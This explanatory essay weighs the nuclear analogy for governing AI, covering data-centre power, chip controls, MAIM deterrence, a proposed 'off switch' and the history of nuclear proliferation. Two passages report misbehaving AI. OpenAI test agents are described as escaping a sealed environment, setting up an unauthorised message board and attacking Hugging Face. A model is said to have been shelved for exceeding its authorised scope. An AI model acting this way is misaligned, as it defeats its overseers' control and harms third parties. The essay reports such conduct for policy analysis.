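The largest AI data centre in operation in November 2026 was New Carlisle, in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, came next with 946 megawatts, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. It also finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

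Epoch AI's researchers find these places through satellite images, building permits and company announcements. They often estimate a site's power from its visible cooling equipment, and they expect about 80% of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. If a research institute can do this with mostly public information, an intelligence agency can presumably do better. But Epoch AI generally looks for sites that will reach about 100 megawatts, and says that smaller ones are harder to find. The hypothetical 27-megawatt run is well below that threshold, so a project that accepted a six-month wait would be much less conspicuous than the sites at the top of the list.

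Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investments in 2026 (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion. The four companies invested $413 billion in 2025 and $224 billion in 2024 (Quartz, 2026). Not all of this pays for AI, but most of the latest quarter's spending went on chips and data centres.

The companies that develop the leading models are also planning very large data centres. OpenAI's Stargate programme had about seven gigawatts of planned capacity by spring 2026, at an estimated cost of more than $400 billion, and was aiming for ten. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Anthropic's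 site at New Carlisle should reach 1.925 gigawatts in 2028.

These companies would hardly spend so much if they thought a few gaming cards were enough. Their spending is weaker evidence of how much compute creating an AGI takes, because much of the hardware serves customers. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from Google, Nvidia and Amazon, all made before ChatGPT's release, that inference (running trained models) accounts for 60% to 90% of machine-learning work.

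### Guarding chips and threatening data centres

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a national security policy on these facts. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They are concerned with superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They propose one policy toward terrorists and pariah states and another toward rival great powers.

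The policy for terrorists and pariah states includes "compute security", which aims to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Anyone selling high-end chips would need a licence that names the chips and the buyer, and owners would have to report any resale or move. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, with help from tamper-evident cameras like those nuclear inspectors use.

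Unlike uranium, a chip can also be designed to help enforce the controls on it. It could determine which country it was in by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places, and shut down if it wasn't allowed there. Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that this would stop all smuggling. They hope China would guard its own chips because neither China nor the United States gains if terrorists get hold of them. For the same reason, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed.

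Between great powers they rely on deterrence, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Suppose one state tries to build a superintelligence before anyone else. If it succeeds and keeps control, it could dominate its rivals; if it loses control, everyone is in danger. The rivals lose in both cases, so they have good reason to wreck the project first. Every state can work this out, and so, the argument goes, none will risk an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures:

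1. spying on the developer's messages, devices and buildings
2. secretly stealing the weights or spoiling the training run
3. openly attacking the data centre or its power supply with computer code
4. bombing the data centre or its power plant
5. attacking many data centres, or threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI

Their precedent for secret sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran. They doubt that a state could protect its project by building it underground. Construction would take three to five times as long as usual, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

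MAIM's name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, but the two threats work differently. Nuclear deterrence is a threat to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM is a threat to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, which is more like Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The attacker has to judge how close the project is to success, and a training run may give no clear warning.

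The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, makes a similar objection. According to MIRI's *Summary* of a paper by its Technical Governance Team, states would have to identify a threatening project and respond before it became dangerous, and the sabotage itself could start a war. The team adds that even states no longer racing for dominance might build very capable systems for economic reasons and then lose control of them.

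Both of Hendrycks and colleagues' policies become much weaker if people can build AGI on ordinary machines. Compute security applies to high-end AI chips, and Sastry and colleagues advise regulators to leave consumer hardware alone, partly to protect privacy, so a project that used gaming graphics cards would never appear in the records. Sabotage could still work against a small project, since spies can hack an office as easily as a data centre, but a rival would first have to find the project, perhaps among thousands of others. People who expect to stay hidden have little reason to fear the threat of sabotage, and Goertzel's public network would have no owner to threaten.

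Hendrycks and colleagues briefly consider a "far future" in which AI development needs less centralisation or less compute. They suggest that AI inspectors could then check a project's code without revealing its secrets. The inspectors would still need to know where the projects were located.

If governments threaten to attack large data centres, they may even encourage developers to spread training runs over many small sites or look for methods that need less compute. Developers already have strong incentives to do this, because they want to cut the cost of training.

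### MIRI's "off switch"

MIRI's team wants governments to stop the race altogether by controlling chips. It proposes an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that would let humanity shut down dangerous AI projects and verify that nobody was secretly continuing them. Governments could use the switch to impose a long halt on developing the most advanced AI, while allowing narrower systems, for example in medicine. The team wants work on the switch to start before governments agree on a halt, because building it could take years.

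To enforce a halt, MIRI's team would closely monitor and restrict advanced chips. It would also restrict the publication of algorithms that greatly reduce the compute needed for superintelligence, and steer important researchers towards safer work. By adding these measures, the team concedes much of the argument from ordinary computers. Data-centre inspectors have to worry that someone will publish a way to build superintelligence with far fewer chips, whereas nuclear inspectors have no such worry about a way to make a bomb from a gram of uranium.

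Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium. They argue that militaries want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and that without verification each side would assume the other was cheating. MIRI in effect replies that verification should be built first. The licences, cameras and inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues themselves propose would supply a good part of it. The two sides disagree mainly over whether rival states would ever agree to stop without being threatened.

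MIRI claims that nothing short of a halt is sufficient because it believes superintelligence is close and would probably cause human extinction by default. Its team points out that someone who doubts this could still want an off switch as protection against terrorism or other disruption. But the switch would centralize power over compute, and Sastry and colleagues warn that such power could help entrench authoritarian governments, though they disagree among themselves about which controls are desirable. MIRI's team accepts that risk and thinks it would be fairly low if many countries built the switch together.

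Timing matters for all these plans. MIRI's team considers chip monitoring very promising now because the supply chain is brittle, but much less promising if it expands before governments act. Sastry and colleagues expect better hardware and algorithms to weaken the controls anyway, and suggest that the controls might delay people from obtaining a capability rather than prevent it. They want governments to use the delay, and the powerful computers they can still control, to prepare defences against AI that will later run on computers outside their control.

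## The case that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon

Some analysts would reject the nuclear comparison even if chips were as scarce as plutonium, because they don't think AI is a weapon. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, argued in a June 2025 AI Frontiers essay that AI is instead a general-purpose technology, one that people can use across most of the economy, as they use electricity.

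Horowitz and Kahn see three differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI has far more uses. It has no ingredient like enriched uranium that a few countries can keep from everyone else. And its strategic value rises gradually as it improves, whereas a country's first bomb changes its position at once. The claim about ingredients depends on how much hardware AI needs and who can get it. The other two could be true even if Sastry and colleagues were right about chips.

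### A technology with thousands of uses

Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and debates about it are full of worries about bombs. Horowitz and Kahn expect most uses of AI, by contrast, to be commercial, and most military uses to be for things like decision support. They accept that a model might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, though in 2025 they thought it uncertain whether that risk was real. They argue that physics doctorates also make such weapons easier to build, and nobody regulates doctorates like weapons. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a doctorate takes years to earn, while a model can be copied quickly and in large numbers.

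Dwarkesh Patel compares AI with industrialisation in his March 2026 essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. Factories made the shells used in the First World War, but few people concluded that the state should own every factory. In the version recorded for his technology podcast, the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel predicts that within 20 years AIs will make up 99% of the workforce in the armed forces, the civil service and private companies. If he is even roughly right, a law that treated AI as a weapon would cover nearly all work.

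Comparing AI to industrialisation is not reassuring, because countries that industrialised late often lost wars and territory to those that industrialised early. A general-purpose technology can therefore matter as much to national power as any weapon. Amodei has used both comparisons, saying he expected AI to reshape policy as nuclear weapons reshaped geopolitics and as the industrial revolution reshaped every economic and social issue.

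Summing up an interviewee's position, the journalist Derek Thompson suggests that the nuclear comparison holds for the parts of AI that are like nuclear weapons and not for the rest. Governments already treat chemistry this way. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes, and its inspectors visit ordinary industrial plants. But a chemical plant makes a limited range of products, while one AI model can write a spreadsheet formula for one user and attack code for the next, so controlling the dangerous part means controlling what the model will do and for whom. Thompson's interviewee wants developers to work with governments to remove the most weapon-like abilities, and says most of the industry already does this for biological weapons.

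Chakravorti (2026), writing in *Foreign Policy*, thinks nuclear weapons are a better parallel for AI than the Industrial Revolution or electrification. He points to systemic risks, the need for coordination, and early years full of brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions. Most of these describe the circumstances in which a technology arrives, and some fit the railways equally well. He and the general-purpose camp could both be right, because AI could have as many uses as electricity and still arrive during a reckless race.

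### Standards bodies or an "IAEA for AI"

Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel whose members supply nuclear material to some countries and deny it to others. A cartel works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. Horowitz and Kahn don't think chips qualify, partly because smugglers have reportedly moved many advanced ones to China, and they expect export controls to gain time at best.

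They also argue that controls could fail even without smuggling. If freely available models that lag slightly behind the best ones are good enough for most businesses, most criminals and the core work of most armies, then controlling the few companies at the frontier would not control most of the uses that matter.

Horowitz and Kahn would instead rely on institutions that already exist. Regulators cover bank loans, consumer products and weapons testing, and could update their rules for AI. Internationally, Horowitz and Kahn would copy bodies that help countries use a widely available technology safely. Their models include the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards that national authorities enforce, and the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates radio frequencies. They think the time diplomats spend on an "IAEA for AI" takes away from this more practical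 work.

This approach suits problems where everyone gains by following the same rule, as with radio frequencies, where a country that ignores the agreed ones gets interference on its own broadcasts. Countries have much less reason to comply with a shared standard on dangerous AI models, because one that secretly trains such a model may get an advantage.

Horowitz and Kahn also list the US Food and Drug Administration as a model. Besides publishing standards, the FDA can keep a drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. Some of the nuclear-inspired proposals in Hatz's review would impose a very similar requirement. Under "affirmative safety", a principle from nuclear power regulation, an AI developer would have to show that its work keeps certain risks below preset limits. The two camps are therefore closer on domestic rules than their choice of comparisons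 suggests.

Regulating AI by sector leaves out models that have not yet been deployed in any sector. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. War on the Rocks recounts that the agents set up an unauthorised message board, found a way onto the internet and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information they needed for their task. Banking and medical regulators would not have been responsible for these agents, because no bank or hospital had deployed them.

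### Who should control it

Private companies, not states, build most AI. The *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval published in translation points out that these companies have strong commercial reasons to hurry and move faster than governments can regulate.

Rebecca Gibbons compares control over nuclear weapons with control over AI in a September 2026 article in War on the Rocks. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide alone to release a model that other people might then use to harm millions. Gibbons finds the comparison useful as a warning about giving one person so much responsibility, but the president and the executive face different restraints. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an order that breaks the laws of war, while AI executives answer to investors. Gibbons therefore wants regulation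 that applies to every developer.

Gibbons also contrasts AI with nuclear weapons on what the Pentagon calls surety, which means keeping the weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Armies guard warheads and build in systems to prevent unauthorised use, while AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. Gibbons argues that if the models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they deserve the same surety as warheads, but she doubts that anyone could achieve it. Her main evidence is the Hugging Face attack.

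The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in TBPN's *Ben Thompson* (2026) that if AI really is as powerful as nuclear weapons, companies cannot expect governments to let them decide how it is used. He was responding to a dispute in which the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to drop its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On his site, Stratechery, Thompson grants that Anthropic's concerns are legitimate but calls its position intolerable because it would let private executives, rather than a democratic process, control a possible source of national power.

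Patel agrees with part of this. He says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that no military can give a contractor a kill switch for technology it relies on, so the Pentagon could reasonably have stopped buying from Anthropic. But he condemns the attempt to ruin a company for refusing to sell on the government's terms. Gibbons reports that courts have since found the Pentagon's action unlawful.

Patel's larger worry is what a government could do at home with AI. He estimates the cost of having a model watch every security camera in the United States:

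- 100 million cameras, with one frame from each every 10 seconds
- about 1,000 tokens per frame
- $0.10 per million tokens

That comes to roughly $30 billion a year, and Patel expects the price to fall tenfold every year. AI could help a government monitor all its citizens, whereas nuclear weapons are almost useless for governing them. This difference seriously weakens the argument that the state should own AI because it owns nuclear weapons.

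Patel rejects both purely private and purely governmental control. He would rely on competition between several developers and on political norms, like the taboo against using nuclear weapons that has held since 1945. Such a norm would be harder to apply to surveillance, because everyone would notice a nuclear explosion but a government can watch people in secret. Patel recalls that American intelligence collected phone records for years under a secret court order.

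The investor Marc Andreessen complained that everyone who used to favour government control of AI now opposed it. The podcaster Rob Wiblin calls that reasoning completely wrong. Someone can consistently want a law that binds every developer and object when officials punish one company over the terms of a contract.

Finally, Gibbons criticizes the idea of a new Manhattan Project. She cites the August 1939 letter, which Szilard drafted and Albert Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt about a new type of bomb and suggesting that Germany might be building one. Einstein later called signing it his biggest regret. Fear of a German bomb helped start a race, though Germany was barely competing and never came close to building one. American and Chinese companies really are competing in AI, but a government could still misjudge how close the other side is to AGI.

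AI is also funded differently from the Manhattan Project, which cost the government about $2 billion, or perhaps $35 billion at today's prices. Amazon alone plans to invest about six times the inflation-adjusted figure in 2026. A government that wanted a Manhattan Project for AI would mostly have to take over or direct work that companies are already doing. Gibbons suggests slowing that work instead, by delaying the public release of more capable models and strictly limiting AI that improves itself, to give the government time to deal with the risks.

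### Does strategic value rise gradually?

Horowitz and Kahn argue that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while an old machine gun or an old AI model does not. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as evidence of how much the first bomb matters.

Nuclear weapons brought a sudden jump in explosive power. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that the strongest explosive known in 1940 was less than twice as powerful as TNT. By 1945 the strongest was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as powerful. Grace attributes the jump to the fact that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between for engineers to use. She sees no obvious equivalent in AI.

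Yudkowsky has compared AI to a different nuclear jump. A pile of uranium does little until it reaches a critical mass, and then the chain reaction runs far faster than people can act. Recursive self-improvement might likewise take off only once an AI was intelligent enough. Grace distinguishes this from the jump in explosive power, which critical mass does almost nothing to explain. Physicists discovered fission less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion, so even if bombs had grown stronger steadily over that period, they would have made about a thousand years of progress at the old rate. The history of explosives is therefore no reason to expect AI to advance abruptly, although it might do so for other reasons.

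But Grace writes about how fast a technology improves, and Horowitz and Kahn about how much advantage it gives. A small improvement can give a large advantage if it lets one side do something the other can't defend against. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) raises such a case. Nuclear deterrence works as long as each side could still retaliate after being attacked, and a large enough lead in AI might undermine that ability.

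To see how, suppose a country has 200 warheads, and an attacker using AI to search for them has the same independent chance, p, of finding and destroying each one. The chance that no warhead survives is p²⁰⁰:

- at p = 90%, it is practically zero, and about 20 warheads survive on average
- at p = 99%, it is about 13%
- at p = 99.9%, it is about 82%

Real losses would not be independent, since one submarine carries many warheads. Still, steady progress in searching could fairly suddenly turn a hopeless attack into a tempting one. The example also makes the bomb look less all-or-nothing than Horowitz and Kahn suggest, because a country's security depends both on having nuclear weapons and on how many would survive an attack.

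Horowitz and Kahn concede that a breakthrough to superintelligence might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven and point out that AI has strategic value long before then. This is the one exception they allow, and it matters because the dispute over AGI is largely about systems that might fall under it. Their argument is strongest for the AI that companies sell today.

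Being first does not guarantee a lasting advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but it did not use that time to stop the Soviet programme, and the Soviet Union tested its own weapon in 1949. A superintelligence would give a permanent lead only if it improved so fast that nobody could catch up, or if its owner used it to stop everyone else.

Developers began to hold back some of their strongest models in 2026, which might suggest that AI has already crossed a threshold. Anthropic first shared Claude Mythos 5 with a limited group of trusted organisations so that they could patch weaknesses in their software. OpenAI delayed the release of its most advanced model. The export control that the US imposed in June on Anthropic's two most powerful models had a similar effect.

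These decisions are poor evidence of a threshold like the one between having no bomb and having one. Anthropic's restriction gave defenders a head start, which makes sense when the danger depends on who gets the model first. Countries do not distribute nuclear warheads even after their neighbours have had time to prepare. OpenAI delayed its model for a different reason, which was that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A company also has to either release a model or hold it back, so its decision will look all-or-nothing even if the danger rises gradually.

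Developers and the government now treat at least some abilities of some models as too dangerous for immediate general use, even though the same models also do ordinary office work. Developers do not stagger the release of ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet program, so that hospitals can prepare for it. This difference weakens the claim that AI is not a weapon at all.

### What an imperfect comparison is good for

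Hatz thinks critics who only list differences between AI and nuclear weapons often fail to address how the comparison is used. In the works she reviewed, she found three uses that do not require the technologies to be much alike.

Nuclear history supplies concepts for thinking about AI. Hatz cites a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race. In the model, spending on safety can increase overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Races between closely matched competitors are especially dangerous in the model.

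Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, considers two games that Cold War strategists used. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each would rather swerve than crash. Kluth thinks Chicken fits AI better, with extinction as the crash. But either driver can prevent the crash by swerving, whereas a laboratory that stops cannot prevent its rival from losing control of a dangerous system. Chicken therefore fits badly, but working out why makes the problem clearer, which Hatz says is the purpose of such concepts.

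The second use is as a source of warnings. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control through the Baruch Plan. One study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that rivals would see similar AI proposals the same way. In another, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, and infers that a leading AI project could not rely on secrecy to give it time for safety work just before it succeeded.

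Finally, the history makes bold ideas easier to discuss. Serious people in the 1940s proposed that nations hand over their most dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, so a similar proposal for AI has a precedent. Hatz's own sources suggest, however, that governments listened to such ideas partly because the bomb had made such a spectacular impression. The *Foreign Affairs* essay in Minval observes that AI has had no Hiroshima, and that recent escapes from test environments are too remote from most people's lives to create lasting political pressure.

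Hatz makes a good case for studying nuclear history but, as she recognises, a much weaker one for copying nuclear institutions. The case for guarding chips like uranium depends on chips resembling uranium in the relevant ways. Borrowed concepts can also mislead. CISAC warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

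LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, are sceptical of the comparison but still take a lesson from it. They argue that, as with nuclear weapons, governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. Domestic rules for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic would then take priority over an "IAEA for AI". Horowitz and Kahn, who reject the comparison altogether, recommend something close to this.

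## What has kept nuclear weapons from spreading

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s (National Security Archive, 2025). There are nine today, partly because fissile material is hard to make and governments keep watch over it. This is the explanation mostly given both by people who want to guard chips like uranium and by people who think AGI could never be guarded. But some countries also struggled with the engineering, and many that could have made the material decided against a bomb. The more those decisions mattered, the less anyone can infer about AGI from whether it has a scarce ingredient.

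### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

The American wartime budget supports the usual explanation. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the spending up to the end of 1945, in the dollars of the time:

| Site | Main work | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | enriching uranium | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford | producing plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Los Alamos | designing the bombs | $74 million | 4% |
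| Everything else | supplies, other research, overhead | $237 million | 13% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together spent about $21 for every dollar that Los Alamos spent.

A later country could produce bomb material for far less than the United States had paid. In 1942 nobody knew which method of enriching uranium would work best, so the Manhattan Project built plants for three of them, at a total cost of about $1 billion. By the 1960s the material was still the largest expense, but an American weapons laboratory estimated that a small country could build the plants to produce its plutonium for $60 million and run them for $10 million a year.

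Cost is also a poor measure of difficulty, because a cheap step can stop a project if few people know how to do it. The wartime physicists expected design to be the easy part. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work would be too simple. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

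### A bomb designed from public sources

Twenty years later, the US government tried to find out how much of this difficulty remained. In the spring of 1964, its nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment, named after intelligence analysts' term for whichever state might get the bomb next. According to a declassified record quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory wanted to know whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design from unclassified sources.

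Livermore gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) describes all three as having little or no experience of nuclear physics. They could use open literature and the laboratory's computers, but no classified material. They had to put questions to the supervising committee in writing, so that an expert's reaction could not give away an answer. The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work took until April 1967.

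Nobody built the weapon. Dobson later recalled that after the final briefing James Frank, the Livermore designer who compiled the official report, told the physicists it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about as big as the Hiroshima explosion. The State Department called the design workable. The physicists thought it was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

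People who knew the project disagreed about what it proved. Two reviewers pointed out that the team had chosen the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem. A government might have wanted quicker results, so if the reviewers were right, a real programme could have finished its design sooner. But Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have managed it, because Livermore hired selectively and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

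Unlike the first designers, the team also knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published physics. Their imaginary country would still have needed plutonium, factories and several hundred workers to build one. The Department of Energy has withheld the report's main conclusions and most of its technical content, so outsiders cannot judge how good the design was. The experiment is decent evidence that secrecy about design was a weak barrier by 1967, but we can learn little from it about how hard manufacture would have been for the same country.

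### The Progressive case

American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. In 1979 the government used this rule against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, over an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland that outlined how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had pieced it together from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants, and that he wanted to show how little the secrecy protected.

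In March a federal judge banned publication. He reasoned that a wrongful ban would damage freedom of the press, but wrongful publication might contribute to nuclear war. While the magazine appealed, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put them by mistake. In September a local newspaper printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November. The higher courts never decided whether the government could lawfully suppress information a citizen had worked out for himself.

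The government had failed to keep the idea secret, yet nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. Such a bomb needs an ordinary nuclear bomb to set it off, so a reader would still have needed fissile material and a lot of engineering. If a court tried and failed to suppress a leaked AI model, fewer obstacles would remain, because the file of weights is already most of the product.

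### Skills that nobody wrote down

Building nuclear weapons depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that bomb-making relies on it heavily. If the designers stopped work and died without training successors, the textbooks would survive, but a later government would have to reinvent much of the weapon. In that qualified sense, they say, people could uninvent the bomb. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, takes up this idea and lists the loss of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

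MacKenzie and Spinardi's main evidence is that copying the bomb took longer than inventing it. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb the Americans were about to test. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave them top priority, but they needed four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Britain also took longer, even though it had sent scientists to Los Alamos. Neither case isolates the effect of skill, because both countries also had to build an industry to make the fissile material. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war took a massive effort.

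Livermore's early history comes closer to isolating the effect of tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article for the CIA's professional journal, describes how the laboratory opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down. The government it belonged to already had fissile material. Its first two tests still failed, and one did not destroy the tower that held the device. But the new laboratory was trying unfamiliar designs and materials, so its failures may be better evidence of how hard it is to invent a new weapon than of how hard it is to copy an existing one.

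Dennis concludes that a country without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, spend more and finish later, but will not have to give up. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people who took shortcuts might build a crude device fairly quickly, so their thesis conflicts with the Nth Country Experiment less than it first appears to. Three talented physicists might well design one bulky bomb on paper, but a reliable arsenal takes people with years of practice. Dennis reports that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War.

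Tacit knowledge does not stay tacit either. Dennis gives the example of a technique for copying DNA. At first, only one gifted technician in each laboratory could make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine that does it. Software could similarly automate the unwritten skills of AI laboratories.

### Whether export controls kept the material scarce

If design secrets leak and skills can be relearned in a few years, preventing proliferation depends mostly on controlling fissile material. Exporting countries therefore restrict sales of the equipment for making it, assuming that most buyers could not build that equipment themselves. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that this assumption is out of date. He examined the history of the gas centrifuge, now the usual means of enriching uranium,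 and concluded that nearly all states could build a basic version without foreign help or any material that export controls could cover.

His evidence comes from 21 centrifuge programmes and, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*, interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He says technology was a real barrier in the 1950s but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s, because ordinary industry improved while the basic centrifuge stayed the same. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with so few people and such modest equipment that many or most developing countries could now do the same. He adds that such a programme would be extremely hard for outsiders to detect.

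If Kemp is right, both sides of the AGI debate overestimate how much physical scarcity prevents nuclear weapons from spreading. A weapon still needs fissile material, but a competent and determined government can make it. The most advanced chips may even be harder for a country to produce than enriched uranium, because they depend heavily on ASML's lithography machines.

Kemp would keep export controls because he thinks they still limit the spread of better centrifuges and of other ways to produce fissile material. He thinks they also hinder governments that cannot run a research programme well. In Libya, and possibly Iraq, he says, bureaucracy and politics held the country back, and restrictions on supply added to the difficulty. For all other countries, he recommends weakening the motives for getting a bomb, by reducing the threats that make governments want one and the prestige that comes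 with having it.

Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, praised the article in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* and said its conclusion deserved serious debate. But he noted that the choice between restricting supply and reducing demand had divided American specialists since 1945, and he doubted one article would settle it.

Montgomery reads the same history more optimistically in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. His main case is A. Q. Khan, who took centrifuge plans from a European consortium, used them in Pakistan's weapons programme and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete and described a model the consortium had already abandoned. Pakistan dropped a simpler project of its own and then, by Kemp's estimate, needed six years to finish the design, whereas countries that developed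 simple centrifuges themselves took two years on average.

Khan's customers also needed many of the same parts, so American and British intelligence could track the orders. In 2003 they intercepted a ship carrying parts to Libya, and what they had learned about the centrifuges later helped sabotage Iran's programme. Montgomery therefore considers the spread of centrifuges a success for nonproliferation on balance. North Korea fits his account less well. It chose a better design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009, although its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium.

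Montgomery's evidence is mostly about countries that bought parts abroad, while Kemp is worried about countries that don't need to. Export controls can slow a government that depends on foreign parts, and its orders can reveal its weapons program. A government that makes everything at home leaves no orders to trace, and so far the world has relied on such governments not wanting a bomb.

### Countries that started and stopped

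Most countries haven't wanted a nuclear weapon, or haven't wanted one enough. Governments have started or seriously considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, depending on the count. Only ten countries have built a weapon of their own, so about 21 to 28 programmes ended without one. One of the ten, South Africa, made six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as the Cold War and apartheid were ending.

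The count is uncertain because a "programme" can mean anything from a few studies to years of development. Montgomery puts Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany among the countries that only explored the idea, and says Argentina and Brazil went somewhat further. Within the first group, Sweden's work was much more advanced than Japan's. He says all seven stopped largely because they lacked a clear reason to continue.

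Other governments had less choice. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, international inspectors dismantled its programme. Libya gave up its programme after the 2003 interception, in a deal with the United States and Britain. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop, and both depended on it for protection. Counting every abandoned programme as voluntary restraint therefore overstates how much restraint there has been.

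Still, many states have chosen not to build nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, say that roughly ten advanced members of the NPT know how to carry out every step in making fissile material but have not built a weapon. That is about as many countries as have nuclear weapons. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, similarly finds that over five decades, states that acquired the technology for making fissile material usually delayed building a weapon or never built one.

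Kemp told MIT News that most such countries seem content to know that they could build a bomb if they had to. Many have close economic and security ties with the United States, and building a weapon they don't need would put those ties at risk. He also thinks moral disapproval of nuclear weapons, which the UN General Assembly expressed in its first resolution, has played some part. He expects these influences to be weakest on isolated governments, such as North Korea's, and on states that fear for their existence.

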